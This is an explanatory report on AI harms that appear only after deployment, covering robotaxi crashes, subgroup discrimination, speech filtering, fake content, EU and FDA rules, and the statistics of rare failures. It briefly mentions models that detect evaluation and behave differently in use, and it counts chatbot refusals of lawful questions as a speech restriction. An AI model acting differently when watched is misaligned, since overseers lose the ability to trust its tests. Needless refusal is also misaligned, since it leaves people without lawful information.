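# Harms That Appear Only After AI Deployment: Safety Hazards, Subgroup Discrimination, Speech Restrictions and Inauthentic Content

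## Four harms and the moment of market entry

Some harms of artificial intelligence (AI) systems come to light only after people start using the systems, however carefully developers tested them. Four of these are injuries from safety hazards, discrimination against subgroups, restrictions on lawful speech, and AI-generated content that passes for something it is not. To find such harms, a regulator has to examine evidence from the systems' use, such as crash reports, complaints, chat logs, and records of decisions and deleted posts.

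A robotaxi accident in San Francisco is one example. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), its software then mistook the crash for a side-on collision and steered for the roadside, dragging the woman 20 feet beneath the car. She survived with serious injuries. The system had passed official checks, and Cruise had held a California permit to run taxis without safety drivers since 2021, according to the car website The Autopian. Pulling out of traffic is a reasonable response to most collisions, and the fault appeared only in an unusual one. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the engineering firm Exponent determined the woman had fallen out of view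 of the car's lidar, a laser sensor that detects objects. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles that November. A summary by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, quotes Cruise as saying the defect could occur after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground." California had by then suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise said one reason the state gave was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the accident.

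### Market entry, providers and deployers

Market entry is the moment when a developer first sells an AI system, releases it, or puts it into service for people outside its own tests. The EU's AI Act distinguishes two forms of market entry, defined in the European Commission's *Article 3*. "Placing on the market" means making a system available in the Union for the first time. "Putting into service" means supplying it for first use to the organization that will use it, or starting to use it oneself. A bank that builds a credit model for its own branches therefore reaches market entry even if it never sells the model. Trials in real-world conditions come before market entry if the tester meets the Act's requirements for them, so a system can injure someone in public before it has legally entered the market.

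The provider develops the system, or has someone else develop it, and brings it to market under its own name. The deployer uses it in its own work, as a hospital or an employer does. The Act excludes private use from the deployer role, so a teenager who talks to a chatbot at home is a user, not a deployer. One company can be both provider and deployer, as Cruise was. When the roles are separate, the provider knows how the system works, while the deployer meets the patients or job applicants and may learn what happened to them. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) list poor information sharing among the main obstacles to monitoring. They wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), after three workshops and a review of 87 papers.

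Pre-market assessment covers any test, review or certification of a system before market entry, whether or not the law requires it. Post-market monitoring is the continuing collection and study of data on how a system performs and affects people once it is in use, including work by regulators, researchers and journalists. In the AI Act, the term covers only what providers do to learn from the use of their own systems and decide whether something needs correcting. The European Union did not change the definitions of provider, deployer, market entry or monitoring when it amended the Act in 2026.

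Providers keep changing software after its release, which blurs the line between before and after deployment. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) sorts risks by whether they occur before or after deployment, but acknowledges that this is a simplification, because developers now release, monitor, retrain and update models in continuing cycles. Each update in effect puts a new version on the market, and the old version's good safety record may not hold for the new one.

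### The four harms

A safety hazard is a feature or failure of a system that can injure people, physically or mentally, or damage property. Suppose a truck is hauling a wind-turbine blade across a junction at night. The blade hangs at windshield height with clear road beneath it. An approaching self-driving car, whose training data included nothing similar, detects the clear road and drives on. Real cases tend to be more mundane. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars that drove past signs closing a ramp. The definition includes mental injury because a chatbot can also hurt someone, for instance by encouraging a user's despair.

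Subgroup discrimination occurs when a system treats a group of people worse, or is less accurate for them, and average figures hide the difference. The group is often defined by a combination of traits. Suppose a benefits agency's model checks 100,000 claims and wrongly rejects 2,000 of them, an error rate of 2%. The claimants include 500 widows with a foreign pension, and the model wrongly rejects 150 of them, or 30%. The error rate for everyone else is still 1.86%, so someone who looked only at the overall figure would not suspect a problem.

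Worse treatment and worse accuracy can occur without each other, and Slattery and colleagues give them separate categories. Accuracy itself can be measured in more than one way. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica argued that the tool's false positive rates, the rates at which it wrongly marked people as likely reoffenders, differed by race. The developer answered that the tool was calibrated, meaning that a given score went with the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both sides used the same underlying data. A regulator therefore has to choose a measure of discrimination before it can use the records to determine whether there is any.

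A speech restriction occurs when an AI system, or a rule about AI, causes lawful expression to be removed, demoted or refused. For example, a platform might train a filter to delete threats and later find that it also deleted posts in which people warned others by quoting threats they had received. The definition includes refusal because a chatbot that declines to discuss a lawful subject also limits what people can say and read.

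Inauthentic content is AI-generated text, images, audio or video that someone falsely presents as a person's work or likeness, or as a record of an event. For example, a hotel owner might have a language model write 4,000 reviews and present them as the work of guests. The AI Act's definition of a "deep fake" is narrower. It covers images, audio and video that would falsely appear authentic, but not text, so it would exclude the hotel reviews.

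### Three senses of "only after deployment"

Slattery and colleagues collected 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies of AI risk and found that 62% arise after deployment and 13% before it. The rest span both periods or have no clear timing. These percentages describe what taxonomy writers chose to list, so they don't measure how often people are harmed. The 62% also combines harms that might appear late for at least three different reasons, and the reason determines whether better testing would have helped.

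A missed fault is one that was in the system all along, but the test was too small to find it. The Cruise software would presumably have dragged a dummy in a test as readily as it dragged the woman, had anyone staged that crash. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) recommend incident reporting as a way to catch such rare but severe failures, which testing may not reveal. The size of the test is the main difficulty, for statistical reasons, but there are others. Rao and colleagues point out that many AI systems can respond differently to the same input, so one correct answer does not guarantee the next. They also cite models that can tell when they are being evaluated. Such models may behave differently in ordinary use, and more tests of the same kind would do little to solve that problem.

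Other harms arise from how or where people use the system, and can be called harms of context. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, they can occur when the data a system receives drifts away from the data it learned from, when users change their behavior in response to its outputs, or when people find uses that nobody planned. Their example of an unplanned use is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and that users soon taught to post abuse. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) extends the point to agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. Many of their risks become apparent only in a particular setting and keep changing as the agents adapt to new tasks. Developers can try to imagine these settings in advance, and the AI Act calls the misuse they ought to anticipate "reasonably foreseeable misuse," but even a larger test set cannot include situations that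 do not exist yet.

The remaining sense concerns aggregate harms, which arise only from the sum of many uses, none of them harmful alone. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, suggest how this could happen in hiring. If a few AI systems screen résumés for many companies, the risk of discrimination becomes correlated across them. An applicant rejected by one employer can try another, but one whom the same model rejects everywhere loses access to a whole line of work, even though no single employer's files show anything unusual.

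Harm can also add up over time in one person's life. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a proposal for evaluating AI systems throughout their working lives, lists dependency, the replacement of human company and the loss of skills among the harms that build up slowly. In its example, a rise in the length of chat sessions may reflect healthy interest in adults and emotional dependence in adolescents, a difference that an average over all users would hide.

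Safety hazards in machines are mostly faults that nobody caught before release. With chatbots, the harm can also depend on who is using them and how often. A reply that is harmless to one person may endanger another who is in crisis, and nightly conversations may do damage over time even if no single conversation does.

Subgroup discrimination can arise in all three ways. The 500 widows might have numbered only five in the agency's test data, too few for anyone to notice a problem. Or the agency might have bought a model that worked well elsewhere and applied it to a population with different pensions. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) mentions a related problem, that testing before release can miss failures affecting groups absent among the early users. The résumé example illustrates the aggregate form. An aggregate harm is different from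 a harm that only aggregate evidence can reveal. Each widow who loses her benefit is harmed on the day of the decision, but she cannot tell from her own rejection letter that it belongs to a pattern.

Speech filters can cause similar kinds of harm. A wrongful deletion harms the person who wrote the post, if only slightly, and testing on the right sample of posts might have caught the error. New slang or a new political controversy can make a decent filter bad, which is a harm of context. If a filter removes a few percent more of the posts in one dialect than in others, people who write in that dialect may gradually become harder to find, which no single deletion would cause.

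Inauthentic content is the hardest of the four harms to describe as a missed fault, because the system usually does exactly what its user asked. If a tester asks a model for a pleasant hotel review, the model writes one. The deception lies in what a user does with the review, and the damage to the ratings comes from the 4,000 reviews together. Tests can show that a model can produce convincing fakes, but not how many fakes people will publish. Even a single fake can be devastating if it is a sexual image of a real person, and the European Union's 2026 amendment accordingly prohibits the marketing and use of systems that make such images without the person's consent.

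### Where the harms collide

Measures against one of the four harms can cause another. Removing fake reviews, for example, can restrict lawful speech by deleting genuine ones. Suppose a website holds a million reviews, 1% of them fake, and deletes whatever its detector flags. If the detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine reviews, the website will delete 9,000 fakes and 19,800 genuine reviews. These false positives outnumber the deleted fakes because the site has far more genuine reviews than fake ones.

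Better detectors would reduce that problem but not eliminate it, because some content is both fake and lawful. The European Commission's text of the AI Act defines a deep fake by whether the material would falsely appear authentic, regardless of whether it is lawful. A satirical video of a politician can meet the definition if it is realistic enough. Safety measures create a similar conflict when a provider makes its chatbot refuse medical questions to prevent injuries, because the refusals also withhold lawful information from people who need it.

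### Signals and denominators

Most evidence from use begins as incident reports, each describing one event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Several similar reports may amount to a signal, a pattern that suggests a harm and justifies an investigation but doesn't prove a cause. Comparing the number of reports between systems also requires a denominator, a measure of how much each system is used, such as its number of users. For example, if regulators receive 300 reports of harm from a chatbot with 60 million users and 30 from one with 2 million, the rates are 5 and 15 per million users. The second chatbot's rate is three times as high, even though it has a tenth as many reports.

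Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that an automated driving system that covers more miles has more opportunities to fail, so it may accumulate more failures without being any less reliable. They extend this argument to deployed AI in general, where a system that serves more people also has more opportunities to fail. In their view, questions about failures should include the denominator, such as miles driven or people served, from the start rather than correct for it afterwards.

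A current investigation shows why the choice matters. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, because its cars had been passing school buses that were displaying flashing red lights or extended stop arms, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo had issued a recall over this and said that its software fix had reached every affected vehicle by November 2025, yet most of the incidents happened after that date. The fix may still have helped, because about a year of driving followed it, possibly by more cars and in more places than before, and the cars may have met far more school buses in that year. To judge whether it helped, NHTSA would need to know how many such buses the cars met before and after the fix. Total mileage would be a poorer substitute, because cars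 meet hardly any school buses during the summer holidays.

A bare count is still useful. Incidents after the fix are reason enough to doubt that it worked, and the inquiry exists to investigate that doubt. Severity can also matter more than number. *The Watchtower Imperative* proposes that monitors escalate findings by weighted severity instead of raw counts, and the dragging of a single pedestrian led Cruise to recall 950 vehicles.

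Measuring the rate of each of the four harms requires a different denominator. For the driving system, it might be miles or encounters with a certain kind of scene. For the benefits model, it is the number of decisions about the group in question; for the filter, the number of lawful posts scanned; and for the fake reviews, the number of all reviews. The company that runs the system usually holds these figures. Lin and colleagues observe that Waymo's access to its own mileage made possible a comparison with human drivers that public incident databases could not support, and that the company also had an interest in the result.

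## What is assessed before an AI system enters the market

The evidence a developer must provide before market entry depends on the product. Software that checks brain scans for strokes needs clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices. US carmakers certify their own vehicles. In the European Union, providers of high-risk systems will have to complete a conformity assessment, while chatbot developers largely decide for themselves what to test.

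### Medical devices

The FDA has three main routes to market for medical devices. A high-risk device needs premarket approval, for which the maker must independently demonstrate that the device is safe and effective. A device of low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route if nothing like it is on sale. If a similar device is already on sale, the maker can use the third route, 510(k) clearance. The FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* describes the standard for this route as comparative, meaning the maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one, called the predicate.

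According to the FDA's draft guidance *Recommendations for the Use of Clinical Data in Premarket Notification* (2023), a new device must have the same intended use as its predicate. It must also have the same technological characteristics, or be as safe and effective as the predicate without raising different questions of safety and effectiveness. Laboratory and performance data are often enough, but the FDA may want clinical data if, for example, the new device is for different patients or the predicate has a newly discovered risk.

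A company that makes a program to flag broken wrists on X-rays could run it on 1,000 stored images that specialists have already diagnosed and count the fractures it finds. This test measures accuracy well, but it does not show whether patients recover better or whether busy doctors stop looking closely at images the program does not flag.

*Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counted 1,614 US authorizations of AI-enabled medical devices up to June 2026, of which 96.2% were 510(k) clearances. The total includes new versions of old products and covers about 1,195 distinct devices. One early decision can influence many later ones. In 2018 the FDA created a category for software that alerts stroke teams to a suspected blocked artery, and it has since cleared 85 more submissions in that category.

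The evidence behind these decisions varies a great deal. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, reviewed the FDA's public information on 903 AI devices. Of these, 505 had a reported clinical performance study, 218 were reported to have had none, and 180 had no information either way. Only 53 of the 505 studies could be identified as prospective, meaning that researchers planned the study before gathering the data, and 12 of those were randomized. Information on results by sex was available for 145 studies and by age for 117.

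The FDA defends the 510(k) route on the grounds that review should match risk. It says that stricter review of every device would delay useful products and take staff away from the dangerous ones, and that most device types on this route have been in use for a long time without safety concerns. The argument from long use applies better to an ultrasound scanner with some added AI than to a new kind of diagnostic software. Scanners and other imaging systems make up about a quarter of the authorizations that Alshahrani counted.

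### The search for trials of 1,357 devices

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for registered prospective trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. Their review in PLOS Digital Health, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to such trials. Twelve had posted results in the trial register, and 12 had peer-reviewed publications. Only three had trials that evaluated outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. Most of the other trials measured diagnostic accuracy.

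The researchers first used a program to search PubMed, a database of medical papers, for the names of devices and manufacturers together with words such as "mortality" and "readmission." A second program collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summary pages. The researchers then searched PubMed again for papers that cited those numbers.

This kind of search can miss trials. It would not find a manufacturer's unpublished study, it did not systematically cover unregistered studies, and some summary pages were not fully accessible. Trials that began after clearance are especially easy to miss, because a summary written at clearance would not normally list them. Windecker and colleagues found prospective studies for 53 devices in a smaller set, presumably because they did not require the studies to be registered. The count is also slightly too high in one respect, because the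 review's own table classifies four of the 34 trials as retrospective.

The true number of devices with outcome trials may therefore be higher than the three this search found, but even thirty would be only 2.2% of the devices. The review had no comparison group of devices without AI, so it cannot show that AI devices get less testing than others. Not every device needs an outcome trial. Software that removes noise from a scan may need only a test of image quality, while software that decides which patient a doctor sees first could affect who survives.

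The trials also provided little evidence about subgroup discrimination. Only nine of the 34 reported any results by subgroup. Of those nine, three covered race or ethnicity and none covered language. Published studies that a register search would miss do not fill this gap. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, a 2026 review of radiology products, found 545 validation studies, only 77 of which reported both the size of a demographic subgroup and the product's results for it.

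### Vehicles

A company does not need a federal permit before selling a car in the US. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets federal safety standards, which NHTSA says cover only a relatively small part of the vehicle. The standards include test procedures, but NHTSA (2020) confirmed that these apply to its own compliance checks. A manufacturer does not have to design a car so that NHTSA can run the tests, so it could certify a car without a steering wheel even if one test called for someone to turn the wheel.

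Regulators wrote most of these standards with human drivers in mind. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) notes that the United States has no standardized way to evaluate automation from Level 2, where the car steers and controls its speed under a driver's supervision, to Level 4, where it drives itself within set limits. A robotaxi can therefore meet every federal standard for seat belts and airbags without a federal test of whether it stops for a school bus. States can add requirements, such as the California permit that Cruise held.

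Federal driving tests for autonomous vehicles may follow. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was working on requirements for how these vehicles behave on the road. According to the Unified Agenda, the US government's list of planned rules, NHTSA expects to identify driving skills that it can assess with "objective, practicable, and repeatable" tests. A repeatable test needs a scene chosen in advance, so it could check how a car responds to a school bus but still miss a fault like the one in Cruise's software.

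For now, federal checks mostly happen after a system enters the market. In September 2026, for instance, Techdirt reported that NHTSA was investigating Tesla's Cybercab robotaxis, which were already in use in Austin.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

The European Commission's *AI Act* covers a wider range of harms than the US rules for devices and cars. Its list of high-risk uses includes robot-assisted surgery, résumé-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring. Before such a system enters the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. The provider must also examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. For most uses in hiring, education and credit, the provider does the assessment itself. Outside bodies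 take part mainly when the system is part of a product that already needs their approval, and in some biometric cases.

The Act states many of these requirements in general terms. For example, a résumé sorter must be accurate enough for its purpose, but the law does not give a percentage. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, but they have been slow to arrive. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that a draft standard on providers' quality management had failed to win the required approval. Another draft describes how to determine whether a provider's measures keep risks at an acceptable level. The European Union has since postponed the high-risk rules, which gives the standards bodies more time.

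### Forecasting harm to people's rights

*Article 27* of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to carry out their own fundamental rights impact assessment before using a high-risk system. The requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. AI in critical infrastructure is exempt. The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and how it could harm them. It must also plan for human oversight and for what it will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

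The duty to carry out an assessment applies to the first use of a system and begins on December 2, 2027. According to *Article 27*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, a deployer may in similar cases rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider, but must update its own if it considers that something in it has changed. The European Commission is taking comments on a draft template until January 15, 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and send their assessment results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act.

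Discrimination and limits on speech are both matters of fundamental rights, so a deployer can consider them before anyone has suffered harm, but its assessment is a forecast. The benefits agency from the earlier example could list widows with a foreign pension among the people at risk if someone there thought of them, but the 150 wrongful rejections had not happened yet and could not be included. The updating rule has a similar weakness because it depends on the agency noticing that its forecast was wrong.

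The assessment also does not cover every AI system that can affect speech. Content moderation is not among the Act's high-risk uses, so a social media company does not have to make this assessment for a filter that deletes posts. A public university that used AI to detect cheating in exams would have to make one, and might consider whether students would avoid unusual phrasing for fear of a false accusation.

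### Models without a fixed use

Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, run their own evaluations before release. They score a model on sets of questions and test whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system. They also use red teams, people who try to provoke harmful answers. The AI Now Institute, a US organization that studies AI policy, criticizes red-teaming because companies choose the measures and keep the process closed. It adds that red teams look for weaknesses but do not establish that the product works.

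European law imposes duties on providers of these models, but outsiders have limited means of checking the results. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which several civil society groups argue that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, such as those about evaluation results and how much computing power was used.

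Independent testers would still have to decide what to test. If a program only detects broken wrists, a tester can run it on wrist X-rays and count its errors. But people may use a general-purpose model to draft contracts, comfort grieving people and screen job applicants. The AI Now Institute argues that such a model is difficult to evaluate for safety and efficacy because nobody knows the full range of its uses.

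A model's average error rate depends on how people use it. Suppose people ask a model only about cooking and drug doses, and it gets 1% of the cooking questions and 10% of the dose questions wrong. Its overall error rate is 1.45% if 5% of the questions are about doses, and 4.6% if 40% are. Testers can avoid this problem by reporting a separate rate for each use, but only for uses they have thought of.

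Regulators could instead test each finished application, as the FDA does with devices. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) found no sign that the agency had authorized a device based on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, by June 2026. In March, the FDA had given a patient-facing application from RecovryAI "breakthrough" status, which can speed up a review. This approach depends on a company declaring a medical purpose, so people can ask an ordinary chatbot about a rash without any company having applied for approval of that use.

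### What tests can measure for each harm

The table compares evidence from before and after market entry for each of the four harms. It includes some tests that a developer could run whether or not any law requires them.

| Harm | What tests can measure before entry | What testers must assume | What only use reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety hazard | Accuracy on stored scans; braking in staged scenes; a chatbot's replies to scripted users in distress | The test resembles real roads, patients and conversations; people respond to the system as expected | Actual injuries and their rate; unforeseen combinations of events; effects of months of use |
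| Subgroup discrimination | Error rates for groups with enough test cases; gaps in the training data | The right groups and the right measure of fairness; a deployer's population similar to the test data | Errors for groups nobody thought to check; how staff act on the scores; repeated rejection by many employers |
| Speech restriction | Share of lawful sample posts that a filter flags; refusals of lawful sample questions | The reviewers' judgment of what is lawful; the topics and slang that users will bring | Number of lawful posts removed; results of appeals; whether people stop posting |
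| Inauthentic content | How convincing a model's fakes are; how often it refuses to make them; whether a hidden label survives editing | How many people will try to deceive others, and with which tools | The share of published content that is fake; how far it spreads; whom it deceives |

The assumptions are weakest for inauthentic content, because they concern people who may never use the system being tested. A model that refuses to write fake hotel reviews passes its test, but a hotel owner who wants them can use another model.

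### Updates after approval

Each of these assessments applies to one version of a system. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. When a manufacturer changes a device, the agency generally requires a further submission. This approach suits a hip implant better than software that its maker retrains every few months. Outcome trials face the same problem. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that the version under study may be obsolete by the time a trial ends.

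In 2022 Congress authorized a partial solution, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes in advance what it will change and how it will test each change, and if the FDA accepts the plan, those changes need no new submission. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) contains the FDA's latest advice for AI products. The maker of the wrist program might plan to retrain it every quarter and release a new version only if it still found 95% of the fractures in a reserved set of images. If the company also wanted the program to detect broken hips, it would generally have to make a new submission to the FDA.

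The AI Act has a similar rule. A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification," a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. It can be hard to tell whether an update qualifies. In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) imagines a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak changes the mix of patients, so the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds new fairness constraints and changes how the system explains its decisions. The hospital's own engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists it is the same system, but many doctors disagree.

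Ferrario sides with the doctors unless the provider had planned for such changes from the start. In his view, a system's identity depends on its function and on all the requirements it has to meet, including accuracy, fairness and explanation. But the provider's position has a practical advantage, because if every such update needed a new assessment, the hospital might have to keep using a model that no longer suited its patients during an outbreak.

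Driving software in the United States does not need federal approval before it enters the market, so federal reapproval after an update is rarely an issue. Developers of general-purpose models largely decide for themselves which tests to repeat after an update. An employer that tests a résumé screener built on such a model in the spring may be using a different version by autumn.

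## Why tests before release cannot find everything

Even if a developer tested a fixed version of its system as thoroughly as it could, it would miss some harms. A larger test would help find rare failures and harms to small groups, but it would help much less with harms that arise when conditions change, or that don't exist until the system has been used for months or by millions of people.

### Rare failures

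A test without failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. It only limits how high the rate could plausibly be. Suppose a chatbot fails in a share p of conversations, and its developer runs n independent test conversations. The chance that all of them go well is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would make this chance smaller than 5%, so the highest value they cannot reject is the solution of

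(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works well for tests of more than about 30 cases.

After 10,000 test conversations without a failure, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the chatbot fails in fewer than 3 conversations out of 10,000. If people have 100 million conversations with it every day, there could still be almost 30,000 failures a day.

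| Clean test conversations | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows, at 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

When a test finds no failures, the true failure rate may be far below the limit, but the test cannot show how far. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives an example in which a model writes code to compare two secret tokens and fails if the code's running time could leak information about them. Two thousand attempts typically produced no failures either before or after the model's safety training, so a test of that size could not show whether the training had helped.

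The rule of three also assumes that tests are independent, but chatbot tests often are not. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) tested each model three times on each prompt. No answer failed in 81.7% of prompt-model pairs, while a small number of pairs accounted for most of the failures. If failures cluster like this, asking 1,000 questions ten times each reveals less than asking 10,000 different questions. If the 1,000 repeated questions produce no failures, the upper limit on the share of questions that fail every time is 3 in 1,000, not 3 in 10,000.

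A test that asks each question only once can miss harmful answers that a model gives rarely. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. Another AI model judged the answers, which probably inflates the 74% figure somewhat. If that judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, at random, it would flag at least one answer for about 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless.

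Judges and testers can also overlook failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a study that found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If testers notice only half of a chatbot's failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles, to 6 in 10,000 for the test of 10,000 conversations.

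Failures on the road are rarer still. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research organization RAND, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of driving. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no deadlier, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. To measure the death rate to within 20%, the company would have to observe about 96 deaths. If the cars were as deadly as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

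The average driver may also be too easy a standard, since the average includes drunk drivers. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* cites an estimate that unimpaired drivers go about 200 million miles between deaths. Showing that self-driving cars match them would take around 600 million miles without a death.

The argument is much weaker for common harms. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that self-driving cars match that rate, and a large test fleet could drive that far. Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles by 2015. Robotaxi companies have since driven much farther, but they did so by putting their cars into service. According to RAND, a short test like the one for a driver's license could show that a car has basic skills, but not how safe it is.

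### Small groups

Tests before release can miss fatal crashes because they are rare for everyone. Tests can also miss discrimination that is common within a group when they include hardly anyone from that group.

Suppose testers recruit 10,000 people and want to check a system for every combination of sex (two), ethnic group (five), age band (four), disability (yes or no) and region (ten). That makes 800 combinations, with an average of 12.5 people in each. Drug-safety specialists apply the rule of three to age and sex groups as well as to whole trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Groups of 12 are too small for the rule's 3/n shortcut, but the exact formula gives a similar answer. If the system makes no errors for 12 people, its true error rate for that group could still be 22%.

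Many groups defined by a combination of traits are so small that a random test sample may include none of their members. Suppose half of the population are women, 3% belong to a certain ethnic group, 15% are in the oldest age band, 10% are disabled and 2% live in a certain region. If these traits are unrelated, a random sample of 10,000 people has less than a 5% chance of including an older disabled woman from that ethnic group and region. Testers would need a sample of more than 200,000 people to expect one.

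One person would not be enough anyway, because testers have to compare error rates between groups. If they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of people they need in each group is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and 7.85 follows from the 5% and the 80%. Telling an error rate of 5% from one of 10% takes about 430 people in each group. With 430 people in each of the 800 groups, the test would need 344,000 people, and some of the comparisons would still raise false alarms by chance. Smaller differences are much harder to detect. Telling 5% from 6% takes about 8,200 people per group.

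Testers can recruit extra people from small groups if they know which groups to worry about. They can also estimate the effect of each trait separately and add the effects together, which takes far fewer people. But this assumes that the traits do not interact. If the benefits model from the earlier example failed only for widows who also had foreign pensions, this method would underestimate their error rate.

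### Changed conditions

Everything so far assumes that the cases in the test resemble the cases in use. Computer scientists call a difference between the two distribution shift. For example, an employer might train a hiring model on old applications, in which a polished cover letter was a sign of a careful applicant. Once most applicants have a chatbot write their letters, polish means very little, but the unchanged model would still pass its old test.

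Slightly rewording a request can also change the risk of a harmful answer, even when the new wording isn't meant to trick the model. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3, another AI model, reword harmful requests and found that the risk could change by several orders of magnitude. They estimated that Phi-4, a Microsoft model, would give a harmful answer about once in a million times when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and 19% of the time when asked how to spread xenophobic beliefs "most potently." That was the worst of 25 rewordings, but a popular chatbot will receive far more than 25 versions of a common question.

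Sometimes the system itself causes the shift. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank decides that a borrower is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely. They write D(θ) for the data that result when people act on a model with parameters θ, and define the model's performative risk as

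PR(θ) = E_{Z∼D(θ)} [ℓ(Z; θ)]

Here Z is one person's data and outcome, ℓ is the size of the model's error for that person, and E is the average. An ordinary test instead averages the errors over old records. Testers cannot calculate the performative risk from those records alone, because D(θ) depends on what people do once the model is in use.

Suppose 8% of a group of borrowers default at a bank's standard interest rate. The bank then starts charging higher rates for higher predicted risk, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the default rate. The model predicts 8%, and 12% default. The bank retrains the model, which now predicts 12%, and 14% default. After more rounds, the prediction and the default rate both settle at 16%. The model is now accurate, but the bank's own pricing causes half of the defaults, and someone who checked only the model's accuracy would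 find nothing wrong. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles like this if the error measure is smooth and strongly convex and the data do not react too strongly to changes in the model. If each point of predicted risk added more than one point to the default rate, the predictions would keep climbing.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves that a medical prediction model can harm a group of patients after deployment and still separate high-risk from low-risk patients well. For instance, if doctors withhold a treatment from patients whom the model expects to die, more of those patients may die, which would make the model's predictions look correct.

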